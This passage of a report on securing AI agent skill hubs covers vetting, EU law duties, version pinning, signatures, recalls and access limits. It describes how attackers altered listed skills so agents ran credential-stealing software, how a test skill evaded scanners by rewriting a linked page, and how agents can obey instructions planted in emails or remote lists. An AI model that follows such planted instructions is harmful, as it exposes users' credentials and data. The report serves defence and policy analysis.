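A hub sometimes has good reason to refuse a skill that poses no obvious threat to the person installing it. Koc and colleagues describe browse, a ClawHub skill that controls a web browser for an agent. It openly promoted getting past CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots) and other bot checks. ClawHub rated it malicious and so blocked it.

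The skill put website owners at risk, but not necessarily its users. Koc and colleagues compare the decision to how security companies treat "potentially unwanted applications", which Microsoft classifies separately from malware. They argue that a hub can reasonably refuse a tool designed for abuse even if malware scanners don't flag it.

The argument for refusing a skill is strong when the skill advertises the abuse, but weaker for general browser tools, which many people use to test their own websites or fill in forms. A program can find some of the clear cases. For example, ClawHub's static rules flagged ten skills for "stealth-browser abuse". A person still has to decide whether a tool's main purpose is to get around other people's controls. OpenAI's rules similarly forbid plugins from bypassing third parties' access controls.

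ClawHub's decision to block the skill is easier to defend than its "malicious" label. Users who see that label will probably conclude that the skill attacks whoever installs it, and the label may damage the author's reputation more than the rule violation deserves. It also distorts the statistics, because the 206 malicious verdicts from May include at least one that was about policy. With a separate label such as "against hub policy", ClawHub could still block the download and give users and authors the actual reason.

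### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act doesn't have a special category for agent hubs. It assigns duties by role, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the main ones as providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Under the definitions in Article 3, the people involved in a listing would probably have these roles:

| Person or organisation | Probable role | Reason |
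|---|---|---|
| Uploader of a whole agent | Provider | Puts an AI system on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it |
| Company that installs the agent | Deployer | Uses the system under its own authority |
| Private individual | None | The definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use |
| Hub | Unsettled; possibly a distributor | May be making other people's AI systems available on the EU market |

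The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers who put systems on the EU market wherever they are based, so uploaders outside Europe aren't automatically exempt.

Whether a hub is a distributor is debatable. The Act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market, and "making available" includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. A company that runs a store, reviews its listings and earns money from it fits that description fairly well. A foundation that stores volunteers' files for free could argue that it isn't engaged in a commercial activity. The operator of an index that only links to files elsewhere could also argue that it supplies nothing.

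A skill may also not count as an AI system. The spreadsheet skill consists of instructions and a short script, and the model that interprets them is supplied separately. A lawyer could argue that the skill is a component, which would give its author fewer duties than the author of a complete agent. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have transparency duties. Many free listings on public hubs may therefore be outside the Act.

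The dates changed in July 2026, when an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The table combines dates from *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, with those from the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first eight bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (softened in July 2026) |
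| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for sexual images of real people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material; older systems must also mark the content they generate |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

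The new bans matter to anyone who uploads an agent that generates images. Under recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers are responsible if they intend the system to produce the banned material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they have not put reasonable safeguards in place. Users break the ban only if they use the system to produce that material.

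Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. An uploader can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but could publish a safer version. The recital doesn't mention hubs that only distribute someone else's agent. A hub that offered the agent under its own name could count as the provider, which would put it in a much weaker position. Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts.

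If hubs count as distributors, most of their duties under the Act will concern high-risk systems and will start in December 2027. Article 24 would require a hub to check that a high-risk agent has the required marking and documents before making it available. Public hubs have no such step today. They would need to identify their high-risk listings by asking authors about intended uses or inferring those uses from descriptions.

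### What the Digital Services Act asks of a hub

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online services that store or spread other people's content, and it applies to a hub with users in the EU whether or not the listings are AI systems. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor what users upload, so the DSA doesn't require hubs to vet everything. Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out.

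The Act's duties increase with the size and type of the service:

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any host | Let people report illegal content; give uploaders reasons for removing or restricting their content |
| Online platform that isn't a small business | Also offer a free internal complaints process, with qualified staff supervising decisions |
| Marketplace where consumers buy from traders, if it isn't a small business | Also collect traders' identity details and try to check them; warn buyers after learning that a product was illegal |

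A free hub for hobbyists probably isn't a marketplace in this sense, because nobody is selling anything. A store that handles payments is much more likely to be one, even if it isn't the seller. Under Microsoft's marketplace terms, for instance, the customer's contract for a third-party product is with the publisher. Sellers there would still count as traders, and the operator would have to collect their details.

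Article 20 doesn't allow a platform to decide complaints by automated means alone. If an author complains that a scanner wrongly blocked a skill, a person must therefore supervise the decision, and running the same scanner again isn't enough. The rule doesn't apply to hubs run by small businesses, which have fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of at most €10 million.

Under Article 7, hosts don't lose their protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content. But a hub that finds illegal content and leaves it up may lose that protection. It isn't clear whether an automated verdict of "suspicious" counts as knowledge of illegal content. A hub could argue that the verdict is only a reason to look closer, especially when more than a third of its listings carry one. Someone harmed by a listing could argue that the hub ignored a specific warning. The hub's position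 would be weakest if the warning identified the exact illegal behaviour and no one followed it up.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a developer in Canada uploads a free agent that reads CVs, compares them with a job advertisement and returns a ranked list with scores. A company in Germany installs it and uses it to choose which ten of 200 applicants to interview.

The stores' rules would not clearly exclude the agent, but would make it hard to run. OpenAI forbids plugins from processing government ID numbers or protected health information, which some CVs contain. Plugins may collect sensitive data, such as a person's religion, only if it is strictly necessary and the user has consented. The user here is the recruiter, who can't consent for the applicants. Anthropic (2026) explicitly requires developers to protect the privacy of third parties as well as users. Salesforce's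 security review could show that the agent keeps CVs safe, but not that it ranks people fairly.

Which provider's policy applies to a CV-screening agent depends on the model it uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Anthropic's directory requires software to meet the high-risk conditions in Anthropic's usage policy, and the September 2025 version counted CV screening as high-risk. If the agent lets users choose their own model, the hub can't know in advance which policy will apply. The hub could require the agent to show the recruiter the reasons for each score and leave every rejection to a person, which would help the agent comply with either policy.

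Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, lists it among the uses with the December 2027 date. Article 6 exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An agent that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them. The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems either.

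The developer, as provider, would have to manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and assess whether it complies. The company, as deployer, would have to tell applicants that it is using the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hub counts as a distributor, it would have to check the developer's marking and documents.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Orrick, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under them only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A major update could therefore bring the agent under the high-risk rules years after its release.

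The GDPR already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A recruiter who rejects the bottom 190 applicants without opening their CVs would take a serious legal risk. Discrimination law also applies, and a hub could test for obvious problems by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether the ranking changes. A clean result would not prove that the agent is fair, since bias can also enter through schools, addresses or gaps in employment.

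The developer might try to avoid this by describing the agent as a general document sorter. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in the instructions and promotional material, which would include the listing page. If the page's example prompts are all about CVs, the new description will not help much. If the description is honest and the company uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 can make the company the provider, with all the duties the developer would have had.

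## Tracking versions, updates and removals after listing

A hub approves a particular set of files on a particular day, but users may later get something different, even if the hub did every check well. The table shows how this could happen to the spreadsheet skill.

| What changes | Example | Can the hub notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The submission | The author releases version 1.1.0, which uploads the user's file | Yes, if it stores the files or follows the source repository |
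| A linked page | The skill sends the agent to a web page for formatting rules, and someone rewrites the page | Only by fetching the page again |
| A dependency | A new release of pandas contains malware | Only by tracking pandas as well |
| The model | A new model follows an instruction that the old one ignored | Only by running the skill again |
| The account | A thief with the author's password publishes an update | It sees the update, but the update seems to come from the author |

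One stolen account can affect many people. Pautsch and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of accounts control most of the packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

### Three cases from 2026

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by the security company Zenity's research team, Zenity Labs, describes skills that turned malicious after they were listed. An attacker set up an account with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's skills. The copies appeared on skills.sh by 5 July with their files unchanged, so checking the files that day would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July, the attacker changed the skills so that they led agents to run software that stole passwords and other credentials. The skills reached number eight on the hub's daily trending list the same day. Zenity noticed them on 1 August, about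 three weeks after the change, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of its report.

Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected. The hub's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills, but that is not a count of victims because it includes repeat installs and adds up several skills that refer to one another. Individual skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, so many users may have installed the whole set at once. Some users also installed the skills before they became malicious.

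The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other in under an hour. Two packages are too few for a fair comparison between registries, but the difference between hours and three weeks suggests that fewer people were watching for changes in skills.

In June, the security firm AIR ran a demonstration with a harmless skill, which every skill scanner it tried rated safe (The Hacker News, 2026). *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the skill linked to an outside page that AIR could rewrite after the scan. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. AIR says it collected only the user's email address. Because AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, the figure shows how far a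 well-promoted skill can spread, but not how often attackers use this method.

In the third case, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub. Removal of one was slow. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed it in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. Another skill gave financial advice from a list of products that its publisher kept online, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended long after the user had installed the skill.

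### Checking who publishes an update

A hub needs to check who is allowed to publish a new version. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub ties each listing to an owner and checks that the uploader may publish for that owner. If the package name of a plugin (a packaged extension to OpenClaw) includes the owner's name, ClawHub rejects uploads from anyone else. Authors can't tag their skills "official", "verified" or "trusted", because ClawHub reserves those words.

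Stolen access keys are harder to deal with. An author who publishes skills automatically from GitHub stores a ClawHub key there, and anyone who steals that key can publish as the author. Plugin authors can reduce this risk with trusted publishing, in which ClawHub accepts releases from one named GitHub repository and workflow without a stored key, though a plugin's first release still needs the ordinary login or key. OpenClaw describes trusted publishing only for packages, and its publishing workflow for skills still needs a key.

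Checks like these would not have stopped the attacker that Zenity found, who owned the look-alike account. The attacker also used a form of trusted publishing for one of the PyPI packages, which established only that the package came from the attacker's own repository. A hub would also have to compare new names with those of popular publishers and send close matches to a person for review.

### Fingerprints and signatures

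A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical contents always give the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. If a hub records the fingerprint of version 1.0.0 when it reviews the spreadsheet skill, anyone can later calculate the fingerprint of their own copy and check whether it matches.

Tracking versions works best when the hub doesn't allow changes to a published version. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* says that each release creates an immutable record, so changing version 1.0.0 means publishing a new version. ClawHub holds the new version back until its security checks finish. An index that points to files on GitHub doesn't hold back updates for checks itself, so when OpenClaw installs a skill through its skills.sh listing, it asks ClawHub for one exact snapshot of the GitHub repository and labels the skill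 "Not scanned by ClawHub".

Recording a fingerprint helps only if the installer checks it. According to an advisory on OSV, a public database of software flaws, OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing this check. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the problem. A fingerprint also covers only the files in the package, so AIR's test skill would still have matched its fingerprint after AIR rewrote the linked page.

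Someone who broke into a hub could replace both a file and its recorded fingerprint. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. The signature also helps when someone steals the publisher's hub password, if the publisher keeps the secret key somewhere else.

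NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue. *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file that covers the whole skill folder by default, including scripts and reference documents. Users can check the signature with NVIDIA's root certificate, a public file that identifies the company's signatures. According to NVIDIA, this check establishes only whether "what shipped is what was reviewed". A publisher can still sign a malicious skill.

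ClawHub does not appear to have publisher signing yet. OpenClaw's publishing rules, as of November 2026, don't mention it. When a user asks ClawHub to verify a skill, the response includes the publisher, the version and the scan result, plus the exact source if ClawHub imported the files from GitHub itself. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* lists no signature among the fields in that response.

Since June, each skill has also come with a Skill Card, which lists who published it, where it came from and what the scan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details rather than relying on the publisher's description. Users have to trust ClawHub for this, whereas NVIDIA's certificate lets them check a copy of a skill from any website themselves.

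### Staying on one version

Pinning means installing one exact version and staying on it. For the spreadsheet skill, the command might be `openclaw skills install @owner/csv-summary --version 1.0.0`. A user who pinned one of the copied Paperclip skills before 11 July would have kept the clean instructions. Pinning would not have protected anyone who first installed the skill after that date, or anyone using AIR's skill, where the change was outside the package. Pinning a skill also doesn't pin the model or the version of pandas.

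Users who pin a version also miss later security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before installing any new release, though this only works if others are checking it for problems in the meantime. A one-day delay would have avoided both of the attacker's PyPI packages, but avoiding the malicious skills would have taken more than three weeks.

### Scanning again

ClawHub scans each new version, but old versions may also need rescanning as scanners improve and lists of known malware grow. Owners and moderators can request a new scan of a published skill, and administrators can rescan skills in batches. Plugin Inspector also scans plugins every night and reports problems, but it never blocks a release.

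Scanning everything daily would be affordable, at about $37,000 a year for ClawHub with the cheapest of the strong scanners in the earlier comparison. But language-model scanners are inconsistent, so daily scans could add and remove warnings on harmless skills that hadn't changed. It makes more sense to rescan when there is a reason, such as a new fingerprint, a better scanner or a new report of malware.

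For linked pages, a hub could instead save a fingerprint of each page, fetch the page daily and rescan the skill when it changes. But many pages change every day for harmless reasons, and a publisher's server could show the hub a different page from the one users see. Alternatively, the hub could require authors to put all instructions inside the package. That rule would have kept out AIR's test skill, but it would also exclude legitimate skills that send the agent to a company's current online documentation.

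When a popular model changes, rescanning an agent's unchanged files won't show whether the agent now behaves differently. The hub would have to repeat its sandbox runs and performance tests, which cost much more than scans, so it would probably do this only for its most popular listings.

### AgentHub's manifest and log

AgentHub, the registry that Pautsch and colleagues propose, combines several of these controls. In their code-review agent example, when the author publishes a version, the registry converts its manifest to a standard layout, calculates a fingerprint and stores the manifest under that fingerprint. Any edit would change the fingerprint and so create a separate entry. The registry keeps information that needs to change, such as the version's current status, in separate records.

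The status comes from a log that the registry can add to but not edit. Each entry has a time and a reason. An invented history for the code-review agent might look like this:

| Date | Version | New state | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1.0 | Active | First release |
| 10 April | 1.1 | Active | Supports more programming languages |
| 10 April | 1.0 | Deprecated | The author recommends 1.1 |
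| 2 May | 1.1 | Revoked | Sends code to an undisclosed server |
| 5 May | 1.2 | Active | Removes the connection to that server |

Suppose another program asks the registry for any version from 1.0 upwards. On 1 May it would get 1.1. On 3 May it would get 1.0, because the registry never returns revoked or retired versions but still offers deprecated ones, which are out of date. From 5 May it would get 1.2. Search results also take these states into account, so a revoked version should not appear to be in good condition.

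The log also helps people who have already used a bad version. A company that ran version 1.1 in April could learn that the registry revoked it, and why, and then check what code it had sent. If the registry had deleted the entry, the company might never have known. Deletion can also cause damage, as when the removal of left-pad, a tiny npm package, disrupted thousands of projects.

AgentHub's manifest is fixed, but an agent that runs on the publisher's servers can still change. The evidence records for each version may then be out of date, since they describe how the agent behaved when someone tested it. Revoking a version would not stop a program that had saved the agent's web address from calling it directly.

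The design is also largely untested. Pautsch and colleagues report results only for finding agents, and their plans for 2026 included checking signatures and measuring how quickly a revocation reaches other copies of the registry. They also leave open who should be able to revoke a version. Malicious authors won't revoke their own, but if the registry can do it, honest authors need a way to appeal.

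### Why removal leaves copies running

Removing a listing stops new installs but doesn't affect copies already on users' computers, because the agent reads each skill from a local folder and doesn't need the hub's permission to use it. According to OpenClaw, users remove a skill themselves by running an uninstall command and confirming the deletion. The change normally takes effect on the agent's next turn.

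TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that, even after the August takedown, people who had installed the skills would not be safe until they removed them by hand. Copies of the malicious instructions may also remain in other repositories and hubs.

Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough. Unit 42 reports that some malware from the early attacks on ClawHub stayed connected to the attacker after the skill was deleted. Deletion also doesn't recover stolen passwords. Zenity Labs advises users to treat the computer as compromised if the malicious code ran, and to replace any credentials the code could have reached unless they can rule out that it ran.

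### What a recall would need

To recall a skill, a hub would first have to find the installed copies. It could keep a list of who installed each version, but that would create a sensitive record of what software people use. The user's agent program could instead send the hub a list of its installed versions and ask whether any have become unsafe. ClawHub already has a service that can answer such requests. It accepts up to 100 exact skill versions at a time and returns the current verdict on each.

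The load on ClawHub would be manageable. If a million installations each sent one request a day, it would receive about 12 a second, and users would learn of a new verdict after half a day on average. Hourly requests would cut the average wait to half an hour and raise the load to about 280 requests a second.

OpenClaw presents this service as a way for programs to display verdicts. A recall would also require the agent program to stop loading a skill once it was judged malicious, and to tell the user what else to do, such as changing passwords. Pautsch and colleagues note that phone app stores can already disable malicious apps remotely. Fingerprints would help other hubs find identical copies, but not edited ones.

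With remote shutdown, a mistaken verdict would disable a legitimate tool for all its users, and someone who took control of the hub could disable many tools at once. A hub could reduce the risk of mistakes by having a person confirm each recall, which would be practical for ClawHub's few "malicious" verdicts but not for its many "suspicious" ones. Companies could also choose to receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to disable the tool.

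A remote service is easier to stop if the hub runs it on its own servers. If the publisher runs the service, the hub can remove its address from the listing and warn the programs that use it, but can't shut it down.

### Bouzoukas's four questions

Bouzoukas (2026) argues in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* that a hub isn't ready to distribute add-ons at scale unless its own records can show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. In Bouzoukas's example, a finance team installs an add-on advertised as reconciling invoices. A week later, a supplier calls to say that a confidential attachment has gone to someone outside the company, and nobody can tell which add-on sent it.

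A hub like ClawHub would fail this test for most of its listings, because skills run on users' own computers:

| Question | What the hub can know | What only the user's side can record |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Which versions people downloaded | Which skills the agent loaded, and which commands it ran |
| What access did it have? | What the files ask for | Which files and accounts the agent could reach that day |
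| What did it change? | Nothing | Which files it edited and which messages it sent |
| When did it stop? | When the hub blocked the listing | When the agent last used the skill |

The hub could answer all four questions if every agent program sent it a full activity log, but the logs would reveal a great deal about users' files and messages and would attract thieves. It seems better to keep the log with the user or their employer and have the hub supply the version and fingerprint of each skill. The finance team could then match its own log against the hub's list of revoked versions. Bouzoukas's standard is much more reasonable for agents that run on a hub's own servers, since the hub already controls the machines.

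A local log might show that the agent sent the attachment at 3 p.m. with six skills loaded, but not which skill led it to do so. Malicious code with the user's access could also alter the log, unless the company stored it somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

Bouzoukas also wants hubs to publish their coverage and response time. Coverage is the share of add-ons with a verified publisher and a clear statement of what they can access. It would be low today, since only about 5% of the skills in the sample by Pandey and colleagues declared their tools without understating what their files could do. Response time is how long the hub typically takes to disable, and to remove, an add-on after deciding it is malicious. For the copied Paperclip skills, that would be at most 12 hours from Zenity's report, but the skills had been malicious for about 22 days. A hub should publish both times, because the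 response time leaves out the period before anyone noticed the problem.

Two of Bouzoukas's other proposals are easier to adopt. Hubs would set a deadline for removing abusive add-ons and notify the people who had installed them. A deadline would have given ClawHub a clear reason to act on the skill that JFrog disclosed in March. OpenClaw's moderation page describes emails to authors about malicious versions, but doesn't mention notifying users who have installed one. ClawHub could reach many of those users through its existing verdict service, without collecting their email addresses.

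## Choosing how open the hub is and who pays for review

Every check costs someone time or money, and any check that can stop an attacker can also delay or exclude an honest author. Hubs handle this trade-off in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Example | Wait before listing | Who pays for review | Who carries most of the risk | Who can be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone publishes, with no scan | Official MCP Registry | None for review | Volunteers, other registries and users | Users | Almost nobody |
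| Anyone publishes after automatic scans | ClawHub | Until the scans finish | The hub, using scanners from outside companies | Users | Authors whom a scanner wrongly blocks |
| Review deepens with risk | Tenable's CyberAgents Exchange | Probably longer for riskier submissions | Tenable | Users, though less than on an open hub | Authors of attack tools, and perhaps newcomers |
| Curated or company-only catalogue | Anthropic's plugin directory; JFrog's MCP Registry | No fixed time | The operator or employer | Users of a public catalogue; the employer in a private one | Anyone the operator has not approved |

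The Model Context Protocol project launched its registry of tool servers in September 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) presents it as an open catalogue from which others can build stricter ones, called subregistries. The project's moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The project removes malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but keeps servers with security vulnerabilities. It relies on package registries such as npm and PyPI, and on the subregistries, for closer checks. If a subregistry rejects an author, that author can still publish in the main catalogue. Each operator may wrongly assume that another has done the checking.

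ClawHub adds automatic scans, which cost it little because companies such as VirusTotal, NVIDIA and Tencent supply the scanners. Users bear the remaining risk, and OpenClaw warns them that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

Anthropic scans every version of a plugin, and by default one of its reviewers then publishes each version that passes. It can also let an author's later versions go live automatically if they pass. While a new version waits, users keep getting the last published one. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026), free accounts can't submit plugins and there is no fixed review time.

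A company-only catalogue narrows the choice further. *Security and Validation*, from the software company JFrog, describes a registry where each project has a list of permitted tool servers and can also restrict individual tools. Employees can't use anything the company hasn't approved, but someone who knows the company's work chooses what is available.

### Tenable's CyberAgents Exchange

Tenable, a security company, launched the CyberAgents Exchange in August 2026 for agents, skills, tool servers and playbooks (workflows that combine several agents). Anyone can propose a listing that points to their own code repository, according to Tenable's *Contribute*. Every submission gets a baseline review. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a deeper review, due to start in September, for selected high-risk submissions.

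The deeper review covers one saved snapshot of the code. Tenable rates how trustworthy the author and repository owner seem, then scans for exposed personal data and prompt injections. It chooses an AI model for the next stage according to what the submission contains:

| Submission | Main concern | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Hidden or manipulative instructions | A standard model, with a separate search for invisible text |
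| Code with a harmless, mostly read-only purpose | Unsafe dependencies, careless handling of passwords, undisclosed connections | Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's model access for defensive security work |
| Code useful for both defence and attack | Whether the tool does what an honest security tool should | Daybreak Blue, then Daybreak Red if Blue refuses |
| Offensive tools | Whether the exchange should accept it at all | Daybreak Red, but only after a policy decision |

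Text that tells an agent to scan other people's systems goes in the third group, even if the submission contains no code. Tenable also treats a model's refusal to analyse something as a reason to look closer. A standard model may refuse to discuss an attack tool, and a careless hub could record that refusal as "no problems found".

After the model's review, Tenable installs the submission in an isolated environment, following only the author's documented steps, and compares its behaviour with the documentation. People also review the findings. Authors must fix serious security failures, but Tenable can accept lesser problems with a written reason and a promise to follow up.

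Tenable hasn't published error rates, review times or costs for this process. Its exchange had just over 100 listings at the time of the announcement, so the process may not work for a hub that receives hundreds of submissions a day. Using a stronger model for riskier work is sensible, but Yang and colleagues found that a more expensive model did not reliably scan skills better. Users also get the code directly from the author, so they may run code that Tenable never reviewed unless they install the exact snapshot it checked.

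### What older registries gained and lost

npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, grew by listing packages almost immediately. Pautsch and colleagues attribute their success partly to openness, since anyone could publish and the governance was clear. That openness also brought a steady flow of malware. According to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026), the security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, and npm accounted for 90% of the malicious activity. Detections on PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. These counts cover only what one company detected, so they don't measure how much malware either registry had.

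PyPI relies on removing malware quickly. PyPI (2025) reports that it processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. It does this with one full-time safety engineer, some volunteers and reports from outsiders, while users create between 8,000 and 24,000 projects a month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Even when a hub acts quickly, users can install a malicious release before the hub removes it. PyPI (2026) describes a malicious release of the telnyx package that was available for 1 hour 45 minutes before anyone reported it, and for another 1 hour 57 minutes before reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine. A faster response team could have shortened only the second period.

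In July 2026, npm moved away from listing packages instantly. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced automatic scans of new packages before anyone can install them. After the scan, which usually takes about five minutes, npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. GitHub also changed Dependabot, its tool for proposing software updates, to wait until a release is at least three days old, except for security fixes. Both changes add a short delay so that someone has time to notice an attack.

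CRAN, the main registry for the statistical language R, and Apple's App Store chose strict manual review. A person checks each submission before it reaches users, so authors wait in a queue. Pautsch and colleagues give no figures for how long authors wait or how many bad submissions reviewers catch.

Obsidian, a note-taking program with more than 4,000 community plugins and themes, is a clearer example of how much work manual review can take. According to *The future of Obsidian plugins* (kepano, 2026), a small team used to review each first submission by hand, but not later versions. The team fell behind as coding agents made plugins easier to write. In May 2026 Obsidian switched to automatic scans of every version and cleared more than 2,300 waiting submissions in a few days. Its staff now concentrate on popular, featured and reported plugins, and no longer read every new one. kepano doesn't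 report how many bad plugins either system caught, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Openness and gatekeeping

Open hubs attract more contributors because publishing on them takes little work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a publishable skill can be a single text file with two header fields, whereas the author of an early ChatGPT plugin had to write a formal specification and run an online service. But more listings don't necessarily mean more useful ones. Most of the public skills that Han and colleagues tested had no significant effect, and Xiong and Zhang found that the least-downloaded half of ClawHub's listings accounted for only 19% of downloads. Obsidian's catalogue also grew to thousands of plugins while its staff reviewed every new one by hand.

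Openness also prevents one company from deciding what everyone can use. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that large platforms have an incentive to stay closed because this makes it harder for users to leave. They discuss digital services in general, but an agent hub's operator could have the same incentive, especially if it sells competing tools.

A hub that accepts nearly everyone can still control what outsiders see. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the hub stopped providing the text of comments. As a result, other researchers can no longer repeat the whole study from the live site.

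A defender of gatekeeping could reply that a hub controls only its own listings. Anthropic, for example, lets users connect to a tool server by web address even if its directory doesn't list the server. This protects authors from a complete ban, but an unlisted author still loses the users who would have found the tool by browsing the directory.

Fees, paid accounts and reputation checks hurt small publishers most. A hub can't easily tell whether a person with no public record is a student with a good idea or an attacker with a new account. But some controls burden attackers much more than honest authors. Anthropic limits each organisation to ten submissions in 24 hours. The same limit would have cut the 386 skills uploaded on the worst day of the ClawHavoc attack to 42 at most, because nearly all of them came from one account. Attackers could open more accounts, but few honest authors would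 ever reach the limit.

The main argument for gatekeeping is that users don't check what they install. Red Hat, a software company, observes that most developers install plug-ins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without reading any of the source code. An open hub leaves vetting to these users. *SoK* attributes the scale of the attack on ClawHub to missing protections, such as package signing and automatic scanning, that older registries took years to develop. It estimates that 36.8% of skills were malicious at the peak. Koi measured 12%, which is still very high for a software registry.

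The strongest objection to a gate is that users may expect more from it than its reviewers can deliver. ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, so a team able to review 10% of the catalogue in March could have reviewed only about 5% by June. Official catalogues can also carry flawed tools. Red Hat cites Pluto Security's discovery of a vulnerability that could make an agent leak secrets in Hookify, a plug-in from Anthropic's official marketplace. Anthropic closed the report because it considered the behaviour intended.

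### Whether a badge makes users careless

A "verified" badge could lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make. There seems to be no published experiment comparing how users treat the same agent listing with and without a badge. Marro and Torr cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her classic work on automation that people who only monitor a system become less able to step in when it fails. Her argument makes the worry plausible, though choosing a download is quite different from monitoring a machine.

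A badge increases the risk per installation only if users would be better at spotting malicious listings on their own than the reviewers are. For example, if users would avoid 10% of malicious listings and the review behind the badge removes 50%, users would encounter fewer malicious listings with the badge even if they stopped checking altogether. The badge could still increase total harm by encouraging many more installations.

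The danger is greater when a badge measures something other than security. Anthropic's Verified label doesn't involve a security audit, so users who take it as proof of safety and drop their own checks may end up worse off. Anthropic reduces this risk by stating the label's limits and by reminding users, before they connect to a Community server, that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

Xiong and Zhang suggest that a hub should show which version a review covered, when it happened, and whether it was a metadata check, an automatic scan or a human inspection. A hub could test these labels by showing them to a random half of visitors and counting how many in each group open the security report. If 10% normally open it, detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 visitors in each group, which a busy hub could reach quickly.

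### Limiting what an installed agent can do

A rival view is that hubs should spend less on judging submissions and more on limiting what each can do once installed. The spreadsheet skill could read the file the user chose and run its own script, and the agent program would block everything else. Similarly, Android apps declare the access they need, and the operating system enforces those limits. Pautsch and colleagues propose comparable declarations for agents.

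Unlike vetting, limits don't require anyone to guess an author's intent, so a hub can use them without calling an honest author malicious. Unlike a review at the time of listing, they also still apply after an agent is updated or a linked web page changes.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out what such protection would have to achieve. They define four properties, and an agent needs all of them:

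| Property | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | An installed component does only what it declares | An image skill secretly reads a login key |
| Instruction integrity | Every action comes from an authorised user's instruction | An agent obeys a command inside an email |
| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only where it is allowed to go | A report the user asked for includes passwords |
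| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions | A paper's praise of itself earns it a better review |

Access limits mostly address tool integrity and are less effective against misuse of access the user granted. An email assistant needs to read and send messages, so a limit that allows its normal work also allows it to forward a confidential message to the wrong person. The stock-analysis skill that Etteib and colleagues found needed network access to work, and it used that access to send every request through an attacker's server.

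Limits are no better at stopping biased advice. Qu and colleagues express judgment integrity as a condition:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

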